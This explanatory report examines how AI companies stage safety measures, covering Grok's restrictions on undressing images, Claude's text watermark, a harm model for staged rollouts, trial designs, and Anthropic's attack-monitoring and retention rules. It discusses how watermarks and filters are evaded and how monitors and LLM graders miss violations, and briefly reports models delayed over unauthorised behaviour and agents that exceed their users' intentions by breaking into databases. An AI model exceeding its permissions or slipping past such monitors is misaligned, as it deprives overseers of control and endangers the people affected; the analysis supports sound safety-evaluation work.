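It is unclear when xAI closed this gap, or whether it has closed it fully. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images even after the testers said the people shown had not consented.

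### Regulators had a gap of their own

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January into how X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Nairametrics (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia also acted.

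But the UK's Online Safety Act covers mainly services where users share material with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. Ofcom (2026) therefore concluded on 3 February that it could investigate X for the spread of illegal images there, but not xAI for the creation of the same images by the separate Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had a wider remit and opened an investigation into both companies. According to CREATe, a research centre, the UK government has since sought powers to bring chatbots such as Grok clearly within the Act.

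EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three risk assessment reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

The investigations have been slow. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content on X, according to its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and it had not yet issued provisional findings. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

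### Did users actually move?

Reporters showed that people could move to the separate app, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many did. The main estimates of the problem don't help, because they describe the period before the restrictions. For example, Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and that 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal clothing.

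Repeating the count on X after 14 January would not have settled the question either, because someone who makes a picture in the app can keep it or send it privately. If every user had moved to the app, a count of posts on X would have made the measure look completely successful.

xAI could measure displacement from its own records by comparing requests on X and in the app before and after each restriction. If such requests fell by 100,000 a day on X and rose by 40,000 in the app, up to 40 percent of them had probably moved there. Some of the rise might have other causes, such as the publicity. Users who went to another company's product would not appear in the records at all.

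### How the watermark reached Claude's models

Anthropic introduced its text watermark to meet a legal duty. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce, so that software can recognise the output as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

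Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, the method that Google DeepMind had tested on Gemini's users. The law applies only to the EU market, but Anthropic marks text worldwide because, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The company is still looking at other approaches, so worldwide coverage may not be permanent. That coverage matters to readers in Europe because a student in Paris may hand in an essay that a friend generated in New York.

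Anthropic started with new models, which carry the watermark from launch, and then added it to older ones. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 18 models, of which 14 had a text watermark in early November. The exceptions were Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. On three of the marked models, including Opus 4.7, the watermark had not yet reached all users of Amazon Bedrock, the service Amazon's cloud customers use to access Claude. The same model could therefore produce marked text for one person and unmarked text for another in the same week, depending on the supplier.

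By early December the list had grown to 19 models, and Anthropic reported a text watermark on all of them. But six older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the word choices are.

Adding the watermark to a model also doesn't mark text the model has already written. Essays and articles that Opus 4.5 produced in the autumn will stay unmarked even if the list becomes complete.

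### What a missing watermark means

A detected watermark means that Claude was probably involved in the text, and that meaning stays much the same however many other products carry watermarks. Claude may have written, translated or heavily edited the text, and the watermark doesn't show which. But the meaning of a missing watermark depends on how many other products carry one.

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, 400 of them written by AI, and a detector finds the mark in 90 percent of essays from marked products and never in a pupil's own work.

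| AI essays that come from marked products | Essays without a detected mark | AI-written essays among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 (40 percent) |
| 20 percent | 928 | 328 (35 percent) |
| 80 percent | 712 | 112 (16 percent) |
| All | 640 | 40 (6 percent) |

If only 20 percent of AI-written essays come from products that mark their output, a missing mark gives a teacher almost no evidence that a pupil wrote the essay. At 80 percent it is useful evidence, but only if pupils don't react to the marking. If half the pupils using marked products switch to unmarked ones, the share of AI-written essays that come from marked products falls to 40 percent, and the AI-written share of unmarked essays rises from 16 to 30 percent.

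The teacher also needs a detector for every company's mark. Anthropic's detector can recognise only text from Claude, because other companies use different keys or methods. If Claude wrote a fifth of the AI essays, the 20 percent row applies to a school that checks only for Claude's mark, even if every other company marks its text too. Most readers also couldn't check a text themselves, because in December Anthropic was still offering text detection as a private preview for eligible organisations such as schools, newsrooms and regulators.

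Even if every AI product watermarked its text, a missing watermark wouldn't prove that a person wrote the passage. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, and short passages contain too few words for a reliable result. Factual passages and computer code often leave the model little choice of words, so their watermark is weaker.

### Does partial coverage still help?

A measure that determined users can avoid may still stop many others, as with the first restriction on Grok. Before 9 January, anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to undress her, and have the result appear publicly under her post. Afterwards, a free user had to find another way to edit the picture and then decide whether to post it. The restriction kept harmful images out of Grok's public replies but didn't prevent people from making them, and Ars Technica criticised X for solving only this part of the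 problem. But a picture that thousands of people see is usually worse for the woman in it than one that stays on a stranger's phone.

Watermarks can also work when only some products carry them. Anthropic expects light editing to leave at least part of the mark in place, so a pupil who copies an answer and changes a few words may still be caught. Pupils who plan ahead can use an unmarked product, but many probably won't bother.

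How much this helps depends on who causes the harm. In the earlier example, suppose 600 of the 800 refused requests come from people acting on a whim, who give up, and 200 from determined people, who move to another product. The filter then prevents 60 percent of all pictures. But suppose also that the unfiltered products have the same mix of users, and that a determined person does five times as much harm with each picture, for example by sending it to the victim's family. The filter then prevents only 30 percent of the harm. For dangers such as biological weapons, where a few determined people account for nearly all the risk, stopping casual users achieves very little.

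Partial coverage can also do harm if people mistake it for full coverage. Similarly, parents might rely on an alert that OpenAI has announced but not yet activated. An editor who trusts every text without a watermark may check them less carefully than before. Anthropic's list of models reduces this risk. X's announcement of 14 January specified the Grok account and Grok on X, but a reader could easily have thought the restriction applied to Grok everywhere.

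### From one company to many

Even if xAI had restricted every version of Grok on the same day, its users could have tried a competitor. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* cites a report in the Times that people were also using ChatGPT to undress women in photographs. A company can restrict only its own products, so extending a measure to its competitors takes an agreement or a law.

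For watermarks, the EU combines binding duties with a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, which describes how companies can meet the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while others must prove to national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

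By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, which deals with marking and detection. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the 103. xAI is not on the list, so it must show in some other way that Grok's output complies with the law.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to coverage because many are small firms, and one missing company with a popular chatbot could matter more than 50 of them. A signature also doesn't mean that a company already marks every kind of output. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's efforts focused mainly on images and audio rather than text, so a pupil may have been able to avoid Claude's watermark then by using ChatGPT.

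A common deadline also reduces the risk that a company will lose customers by acting. Some customers have harmless reasons to avoid a watermark. Axios gives the example of a press office that uses Claude only to tidy up or translate a release its staff wrote, and could end up with a text that carries an AI mark. If Anthropic alone marked its text, such customers might leave for a competitor. They have less reason to leave if the competitor must soon mark its text too.

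The EU has also extended its rules on fake nude pictures to every provider. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems made to create such pictures, as well as systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent their creation (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The ban should cover xAI's separate app and its competitors as well as Grok on X. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best response while regulators have yet to enforce existing rules.

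Neither law reaches everyone. A user can turn to a service that ignores EU law, or download an open model and run it without a watermark or filter. Both take more effort than opening another popular app, so common rules should reduce switching much more among casual users than among determined ones.

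## When does staging do less harm than launching everywhere?

Common rules can specify which products need a safeguard, but each company still has to decide how fast to introduce its own. Staging prevents the most harm when the safeguard has a serious defect. It does the most harm when the safeguard works, because people outside the trial wait for protection they could have had. The developer has to choose before it knows whether the safeguard works or has a serious defect.

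*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that makes a similar choice for ordinary software. The company sets a budget for the harm a new feature may do during its trial, and an acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. The algorithm expands the trial as fast as these limits allow. If the acceptable chance is 5 percent over five stages, for example, each stage can use about 1 percentage point of it. Li and colleagues recognise that launching good features slowly has a downside, but their budget counts only harm to users who receive the new version, so for a safeguard it would leave out harm to users who are still waiting.

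### A model that counts both groups

The following model is original to this comparison, and nobody has tested it against real launches. It uses seven quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the measure is seriously defective
- *h* is the daily harm that a sound measure prevents at full coverage
- *d* is the daily harm that a defective measure causes at full coverage
- *f* is the trial's share of traffic
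- *T* is the length of the trial in days
- *s* is the chance that the trial reveals the defect
- *L* is the number of days needed to find and undo a defect at full scale

In a simultaneous deployment, a sound measure protects everyone from the first day. A defective one does harm for *L* days, so the expected harm is *qdL*.

A staged rollout can do harm in three ways. If the measure is sound, people outside the trial go unprotected for *T* days, which adds (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*hT*. If it is defective, it harms the people in the trial, which adds *qfdT*. And if the trial misses the defect, the full launch does the same harm as a simultaneous one, which adds *q*(1 − *s*)*dL*. Staging therefore does less expected harm when

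(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*hT* + *qfdT* + *q*(1 − *s*)*dL* < *qdL*

Moving the last two terms on the left to the right gives

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*hT* < *qd*(*sL* − *fT*)

The left side is the expected harm from making people wait for a measure that works. On the right, *sL* is the average number of days of full-scale damage that the trial prevents, and *fT* is the damage the trial does, also in full-scale days. If *fT* is at least as large as *sL*, staging cannot do less harm, however bad the defect is.

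### How bad must the defect be?

Suppose the chance of a serious defect is 10 percent, and a 14-day trial on 1 percent of traffic has an 80 percent chance of revealing it. At full scale, the defect would take two days to find and undo. The condition becomes 12.47*h* < 0.146*d*, so staging does less harm only if *d* is more than about 85 times *h*. Each of the other rows below changes one of these values.

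| Change | Staging does less harm if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 85 × *h* |
| The trial lasts 1 day | 5.6 × *h* |
| The trial has a 20 percent chance of revealing the defect | 480 × *h* |
| The chance of a defect is 1 percent | 940 × *h* |
| The chance of a defect is 50 percent | 9.5 × *h* |
| Finding and undoing the defect takes 20 days at full scale | 7.9 × *h* |

Ratios this large are possible because a safeguard against rare harm can disrupt everyone's work when it breaks. On the imaginary product with 10 million conversations a day, the classifier stops 900 harmful requests daily. Suppose a defect makes it block 2 million harmless requests a day and stop no harmful ones. The 14-day trial then does less harm than launching everywhere only if missing a harmful request is less than about 26 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The limit is about 400 times for the one-day trial.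 A spam filter might meet either condition, but a filter that blocks help with biological weapons would probably meet neither.

If the trial is certain to reveal the defect and takes exactly as long as finding and undoing it would take at full scale, the condition reduces to *d*/*h* > (1 − *q*)/*q*, where the right side is the odds that the measure is sound. With a 10 percent chance of a defect, *d* must be more than 9 times *h*.

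The figure of 5.6 for the one-day trial is often too low, because *s* depends on *f* and *T*. Under the formula for seeing at least one failure, a defect with an 80 percent chance of appearing within 14 days has only an 11 percent chance of appearing on the first day. If *s* is 11 percent, *d* must exceed about 43 times *h*.

A developer can shorten the wait without losing evidence by making the trial larger. Covering 14 percent of traffic for one day includes as many conversations as covering 1 percent for 14 days, and reduces the figure to about 5.3. A defect does the same total damage in both trials, but everyone else waits one day instead of two weeks. This works only for faults that appear immediately and engineers can recognise within a day.

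A clean trial also lowers the chance that the measure is defective, from 10 percent to about 2 percent in the first example. A second identical trial would be justified only if *d* exceeded about 430 times *h*. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* explains that economists have found a similar pattern in decisions about new technology. In one model, it is best to adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gather more information only in between.

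The best length for a trial also depends on how long the measure will be in use. *Test & Roll* (2018), which deals with marketing experiments, bases the size of a trial on the number of people the company can still reach. It recommends far smaller trials than standard statistics does, even though smaller trials lead to the wrong choice more often. If a developer expects to replace a classifier after two months, a two-week trial takes up almost a quarter of the classifier's useful life.

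### Where the model is too simple

The model leaves out the wait for a repaired version. If the developer would find a defect within two days at full scale but only after 14 days in a trial, the repair also comes later. Including this delay raises the first figure from 85 to about 94.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem, because the model adds up harm as if all kinds were comparable. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using more of a technology from learning by letting time pass. In their model, nobody can scale the technology back, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. That is a good reason to stage a measure that is hard to withdraw, such as a file on customers' own computers, but a weaker reason to stage a hosted classifier, which engineers can switch off in minutes.

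But waiting can do irreversible harm too. In *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in which a regulator can approve a promising drug now or wait two years for another trial. They calculate that patients would lose 127.4 years of good health because of the wait, but that better evidence would save 435.5 years over the following decade, so the regulator should wait.

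The smaller number counts only the health that patients lose during those two years, which makes sense if they can still take the drug afterwards. Krebs and colleagues estimate that the new drug gives each patient one more year of good health on average than the old treatment. If the 900 patients who miss it can never catch up, waiting loses them about 900 years of good health before discounting, and the regulator should approve the drug at once. Whether people can catch up later also matters for a safeguard. A teenager who gets a break reminder a month late has probably lost little, but one who needed a crisis alert during that month may have suffered harm that a later alert can't undo.

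The model also leaves out who suffers the harm. In a variation of the drug example, the new drug cures 88 percent of one half of the patients and 42 percent of the other half, while the old treatment cures 55 percent of both. The new drug still has the higher average, at 65 percent, but half the patients would do better on the old treatment. A developer can reduce this problem by applying the condition to each group separately. If a self-harm filter protects most users but might interrupt the work of crisis counsellors, the developer could launch it for the public immediately and run a trial at counselling services.

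Some defects go unnoticed for a long time even at full scale, which makes *L* very large. If the trial has a 20 percent chance of revealing such a defect and the developer would otherwise need 200 days, *d* has to exceed only about 3 times *h*. But a defect that nobody notices among all users will usually escape a small trial too, so staging helps here only if people examine the trial more closely than they would examine the finished product. They may often do so. In medicine, according to *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, early adoption is often a "research killer", because people have less drive to collect evidence once a technology is in general use.

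Displacement reduces *h*, so it also reduces the harm from a delay. For example, a short delay in one company's watermark does readers little harm while its competitors leave their text unmarked, but more once all of those competitors mark theirs.

### Withholding the product until the safeguard is ready

When a safeguard is meant for a new model, the developer can also hold back the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5 to the public.

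People outside such a programme miss the model's benefits rather than protection. If *b* is the daily value of those benefits, it takes the place of *h* in the condition:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*bT* < *qd*(*sL* − *fT*)

Staging the model together with its safeguard is therefore better than staging the safeguard alone whenever *b* is smaller than *h*.

A developer can also withhold the model from everyone while it improves the safeguard. Each day of waiting gives up *b* and avoids the harm *m* that the unfinished safeguard would have let through. Withholding is worthwhile on any day when *m* is larger than *b*, however many days the work takes. A broad safeguard is a middle option, because it lowers *m* at once but gives up part of *b*, as Fable 5's biology classifier did.

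Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for these models, and he called such delays "costly". The six weeks in the headline refer to a separate delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

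Anthropic's pause probably does limited harm to most users. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had updated its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, so customers wait only for the new models' improvements over those. The delay may matter more to Anthropic. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

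Withholding a model also has less effect when a rival offers a similar one, because ordinary users and attackers alike lose little by waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) accounts for this in its model of open-weight releases by including the chance that people obtain a substitute.

Staging may do the most harm to people who would have used the model for protection. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable to cyberattacks, and only a tiny fraction of them had Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares early access for defenders with a public release and with withholding the model from both attackers and defenders. In its simulations, early access usually works best because it is the only option that gives defenders a head start.

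Landolt and colleagues calculate a best head start of 24 weeks for Mythos Preview, far more than the nine weeks before Fable 5. That figure is not a good guide to the right release date, because they chose the penalty for delay themselves and used language models to estimate how much attackers and defenders could do. They also assume that public release gives attackers the model's full abilities, whereas Fable 5 came with safeguards.

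Some problems leave a developer little choice but to delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Filtering users' requests can't fully prevent such behaviour, because a harmless request may lead to it.

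Open models are another such case. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for more safety tests, the second delay that summer, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports. Sam Altman explained that the company couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI can't repair copies already downloaded, so *L* has no upper limit.

### The earlier cases

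Nobody has published the values needed to calculate the condition for a real launch, but the known cases differ enough to compare them roughly.

| Case | Harm from waiting | Could a trial reveal the defect? | Better strategy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty rule | Probably small over an hour | Almost certainly | A very short staged rollout |
| Fable 5's launch classifiers | Severe if people had the model without them | Wrong blocks yes, a skilled bypass probably not | Cover everyone who has the model |
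| Fable 5's narrower biology classifier | Some users keep getting weaker answers | New misses only if testers attack it | Staged, with the old classifier for the rest |
| Claude for Chrome | People wait for a useful product | Attacks already in circulation | Stage the product and its safeguards together |
| ChatGPT's age predictor | Teenagers keep the adult version | Misclassified adults yes, missed teenagers rarely | A short trial, or a strict threshold for everyone |

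The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest case for staging, because many computers had to be repaired by hand, which made *L* several days for them. By contrast, the trial of the GPT-4o update didn't measure sycophancy, so a longer trial would have increased *fT* and left *s* close to zero.

The age predictor is the hardest case to judge. If most misclassified adults verify their age, *d* is fairly low, which favours a faster launch. If many adults refuse the check or have no suitable document, *d* is higher. It would be higher still if OpenAI also used the predictor to control access to erotic content, which is a reason to launch the two separately.

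## How can a staged rollout be designed to produce evidence?

A staged rollout can do less harm than a full launch only if its early stages have a good chance of revealing a defect. The developer can raise that chance by deciding, before the safety measure reaches its first user, who receives it at each stage, what engineers count, which results lead to which action, and who may stop the rollout.

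### Shadow deployment first

A shadow deployment changes no answers, so the developer can run it on every product at once and see where the results differ. If a new classifier flags 0.05 percent of conversations in the chat app but 0.4 percent of API requests, engineers know to examine the API flags before they block anything. They can also calculate how many flags each later stage will produce and how many reviewers they need. Because a shadow deployment protects nobody while it runs, it should have a fixed end date.

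How soon live trials should follow depends on what the system can do. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes rules for accepting changes that AI agents make to their own prompts, memory and tools. He thinks a canary on part of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but that a shadow deployment or human approval of each action is more suitable for one that can alter records or trigger actions elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, so a classifier that adds a warning can go live sooner than one that closes accounts.

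### Who receives the measure next

Testing the measure on randomly chosen users gives the best estimate of how it will affect everyone. The developer should choose accounts at random rather than requests, because if each request has a 5 percent chance of going through the new classifier, a user blocked by the classifier can resend the request and avoid it 95 percent of the time.

Starting with the users most likely to cause or suffer harm protects more people per account covered, and it produces evidence about misses much sooner. In the earlier example, a random 1 percent of traffic contains ten harmful requests a day. If the developer can identify 1 percent of traffic that contains a fifth of all harmful requests, that traffic contains 200 a day. The developer can leave a random half of those accounts on the old classifier for comparison and still collect 200 harmful requests per group in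 two days instead of 20. But the false positive rate among these users may be very different from everyone else's, so the developer also needs a random group.

A third option is to introduce the measure next in the product least like the others. After a successful trial in the chat app, a trial in the phone app will probably give a similar result. A trial in the API, with its long prompts and unfamiliar tools, is more likely to reveal a problem, and it is better to find one while coverage is small.

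### What to count

A developer can calculate a measure's catch rate only if it knows how many harmful requests were sent. During a live stage, staff can send known attacks from test accounts and check whether the measure stops them. These attacks also test whether the product blocks the requests that the measure flags.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers deciding on an agent's release look at both outcomes, such as catastrophic failures, and process, such as how often the agent broke a rule and how completely the system recorded its steps. If a monitor records only 60 percent of an agent's actions, the number of violations may be low only because the monitor missed the other 40 percent.

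Developers often use a language model to grade the results, and a lenient grader can spoil the trial. Lonkar simulated this with 3,000 series of ten proposed changes, some beneficial and some harmful. When the grader was lenient enough, a rule that used its scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the series. A second rule first compared the grader with a trusted procedure on a separate sample and corrected for the difference. It accepted no harmful changes, but with 5,000 samples per change it rejected about a third of the beneficial ones. With 20,000 samples, it accepted all the beneficial changes. The simulation involved no real agents, and its grader was wrong by a constant amount, which is easier to correct than an error that occurs only with one kind of answer. To make this correction when testing a safeguard, people could grade a random sample of the conversations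 the model graded.

### When to widen, hold or reverse

The developer should write down the limits before the stage begins, or it will be tempted to adjust them to the results. A plan for a classifier that replaces an older one might look like this, with invented limits:

| Result | Widen | Hold | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Clearly under 0.1 percent | Too little data to tell | Clearly over 0.1 percent |
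| Planted attacks caught | At most 5 points fewer than the old classifier | Too little data to tell | Clearly more than 5 points fewer |
| Appeals answered within a day | At least 95 percent | Under 95 percent, until more reviewers start work | Not a reason to reverse |

The rollout widens only if all three results are good, and one bad result is enough to hold or reverse it. Because engineers will check the numbers every day, "clearly" has to mean clear by a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks.

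The second row describes a non-inferiority test, which checks that something new is not worse than something old by more than an agreed margin. If both classifiers catch 90 percent of attacks and the margin is 5 percentage points, the test requires about 450 planted attacks on each classifier to give the new one an 80 percent chance of passing. A margin of 2 points would require about 2,800 on each.

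Small permitted losses can add up. If each new classifier's catch rate may be up to 5 percentage points lower than the previous one's, four replacements could all pass and still lower the rate from 90 to 70 percent. Lonkar proposes comparing every change with one fixed reference version. The developer may replace the reference only after a separate test, and any loss it accepts in that test counts towards a running total.

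Lonkar would keep the existing version whenever the results are inconclusive. That is reasonable for an ordinary update, but when a safeguard has no earlier version, it leaves people unprotected because the trial was too small. The plan should therefore also specify what happens if the results are still unclear when the trial ends. For a measure against severe harm, the developer might expand the rollout anyway unless it has found a serious fault.

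### Why the measure should stay the same during a stage

When engineers correct a classifier's mistakes as soon as they see them, the rollout's results mix different versions. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.2 percent of harmless requests in the first week. Engineers relax its threshold, and the rate falls to 0.04 percent in the second. The two-week average of 0.12 percent describes neither version. The relaxed classifier probably also misses more attacks, but the attacks planted in the first week can't show how many more because they tested the stricter version.

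Lonkar argues that a candidate must not change during its canary release, because engineers would then be monitoring something different from what passed the offline tests. If a change is unavoidable, he would treat the result as a new candidate. The earlier trial would not count as evidence for it, and the cases engineers used to make the correction could not serve as an independent test.

This rule is harder to follow with safeguards, because attackers can find a bypass before a stage ends. The developer should repair a serious bypass immediately and accept the loss of evidence. It can keep the measure at its current coverage and start counting again from the repair. If it records the version number with every decision, it can later separate the data from before and after the repair.

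### Who can stop it

Lonkar recommends that every canary have an explicit stop condition and someone explicitly authorized to stop it. He would also assign each change to a risk tier before anyone sees results. A wording change might need little approval, while a change to safety controls would need higher-level approval and possibly a longer canary.

Pausing the rollout of a safeguard leaves it in place where it has already been introduced and delays it for the next group, while withdrawing it removes protection from people who already have it. An engineer on duty should be able to pause any rollout, and to withdraw a measure that is crashing the product. But if the faulty measure is the filter against weapons requests, switching it off may be worse than the fault. In that case, the engineer also needs the authority to restore an older filter or take the affected product offline.

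Large medical trials often have an independent committee that examines interim results and can recommend stopping. An AI company could give a similar role to people whose success doesn't depend on the launch. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to pause the GPT-4o update for a few days if its testers felt uneasy, someone could have investigated before the release.

### The stepped-wedge trial

Medical researchers sometimes have to evaluate a treatment that everyone will receive. They can use a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group starts without the treatment and the groups switch to it at different times, in random order. A well-known early example is the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study of the 1980s, in which vaccination teams across the country began giving the hepatitis B vaccine one after another.

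A developer with four products could introduce a safeguard in the same way:

| Product | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Off | On | On | On | On |
| API | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Chat website | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| Phone app | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

The usual analysis describes the rate of harm in product *i* during period *t* as

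*Y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *θX*ᵢₜ + random error

where *a*ᵢ is the product's usual level, *b*ₜ is whatever affects all products in that period, and *X*ᵢₜ is 1 when the safeguard is on and 0 when it is off. The trial estimates *θ*, the average change in the rate of harm that the safeguard causes.

The period term *b*ₜ is essential. If the safeguard did nothing but the underlying model was improving, harmful answers might fall from 10 per 100,000 conversations in the first period to 9, 8, 7 and 6 in the later ones. The ten "off" cells of the table would then average 9 and the ten "on" cells 7, because the "on" cells come mostly from later periods. Analysts who simply compared these averages would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had reduced harmful answers by 22 percent. The difference disappears when they compare products within the same period.

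That correction works only for trends that all products share. If schools close in period 3 and homework questions disappear from the chat website alone, the estimate of the safeguard's effect may include part of that change. The equation also assumes that the safeguard works equally well in its first period and its fourth, which would be wrong for a warning that people learn to ignore.

Displacement can distort the result even more. If the filter reaches the browser extension and 100 harmful requests a day move from there to the API, the extension's count falls by 100 and the API's rises by 100. The comparison shows a difference of 200, although the total has not changed. The developer should therefore also add up the harm across all products.

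Four products can receive a measure in only 24 possible orders, so even if the results fit the chosen order better than any other, that would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. Randomising 40 groups of business customers instead would give a much more reliable answer.

Compared with a launch on all products in period 2, this design leaves products without the safeguard for six extra product-periods in total. If a period is a week, the phone app alone waits three extra weeks. The random order also means the developer can't choose to protect the most dangerous product first. A compromise is to put the high-risk products in the first steps and randomise only within each risk level, although that leaves fewer possible orders. The design's drawbacks are smallest when the company can't cover every product at once anyway, for example because it has too few reviewers. Some products then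 have to wait, and randomising the order adds no delay overall.

### When is a holdout group defensible?

By the end of a stepped-wedge trial everyone has the safety measure, while a holdout group can go without it for months. On the imaginary product, a 1 percent holdout lets through nine harmful requests a day that the classifier would have stopped, or about 270 a month.

Medical ethics offers a useful test. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random when there is genuine uncertainty among experts about which is better. By that standard, a holdout is defensible for a break reminder, which might help people or only annoy them. It isn't defensible for a filter that has already been shown by testing to stop requests for nerve agents. Most safeguards are somewhere in between, and these conditions make a holdout easier to justify:

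- the possible harm is minor or reversible
- the holdout group keeps all existing protections
- it excludes people known to be at high risk
- someone checks the results during the trial and can end it early

Consent is also a problem, because chatbot users rarely know that they are in an experiment, whereas patients in a trial usually agree to take part. Even if users agreed, their consent wouldn't cover the other people whom safeguards often protect. A user can accept the risk of going without a break reminder, but turning off a filter against fake nude pictures puts the women who could be depicted at risk, and the user can't consent for them.

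A shorter holdout does proportionally less harm. A one-week holdout lets through about 63 requests, compared with 270 for a month. The developer could also rotate the group so that nobody is in it for more than a day, but would then learn nothing about effects that build up over time.

A company can often avoid leaving some users unprotected by comparing two versions of a measure. It could give half of its users a strict age threshold and half an ordinary one, or test two wordings of a warning. The comparison shows which version works better, but if both perform equally well, both may be useless. To find out whether a warning works at all, the company can refuse the harmful request for everyone but show the warning to only some users. OpenAI could use this design to test its new warnings to people who look for child abuse material, while still refusing all of their requests.

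### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Anthropic's monitoring for its most capable models is a rare case of a company imposing a safeguard on all affected customers and then rebuilding it with some of them. Before June 2026, eligible business customers could have zero data retention, under which Anthropic deletes each prompt and answer after returning the answer. With this data deleted, Anthropic cannot compare today's requests with last week's, or shadow-test a monitor that would compare them.

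When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, be kept for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. By default no employee could read the data, but a small group of approved reviewers could read conversations that automated systems had flagged. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

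Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be "unpopular with customers" and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. By then, OpenAI was previewing a safety system that didn't require data retention.

Many customers accepted the reason for the rule but still couldn't use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change contracts. Some businesses also work under strict rules about who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review any flags.

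### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. They included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) lists Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe among the companies that tested the system privately before the public beta.

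The early version opened to eligible customers on 23 November. The data are still kept for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud storage and under the customer's encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally runs 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't open the related data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the system also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

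The rollout went platform by platform and hasn't yet reached Microsoft Foundry. It also has gaps within a platform. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the zero-retention promise doesn't cover features such as uploaded files, and that customers shouldn't rely on the API to block those features.

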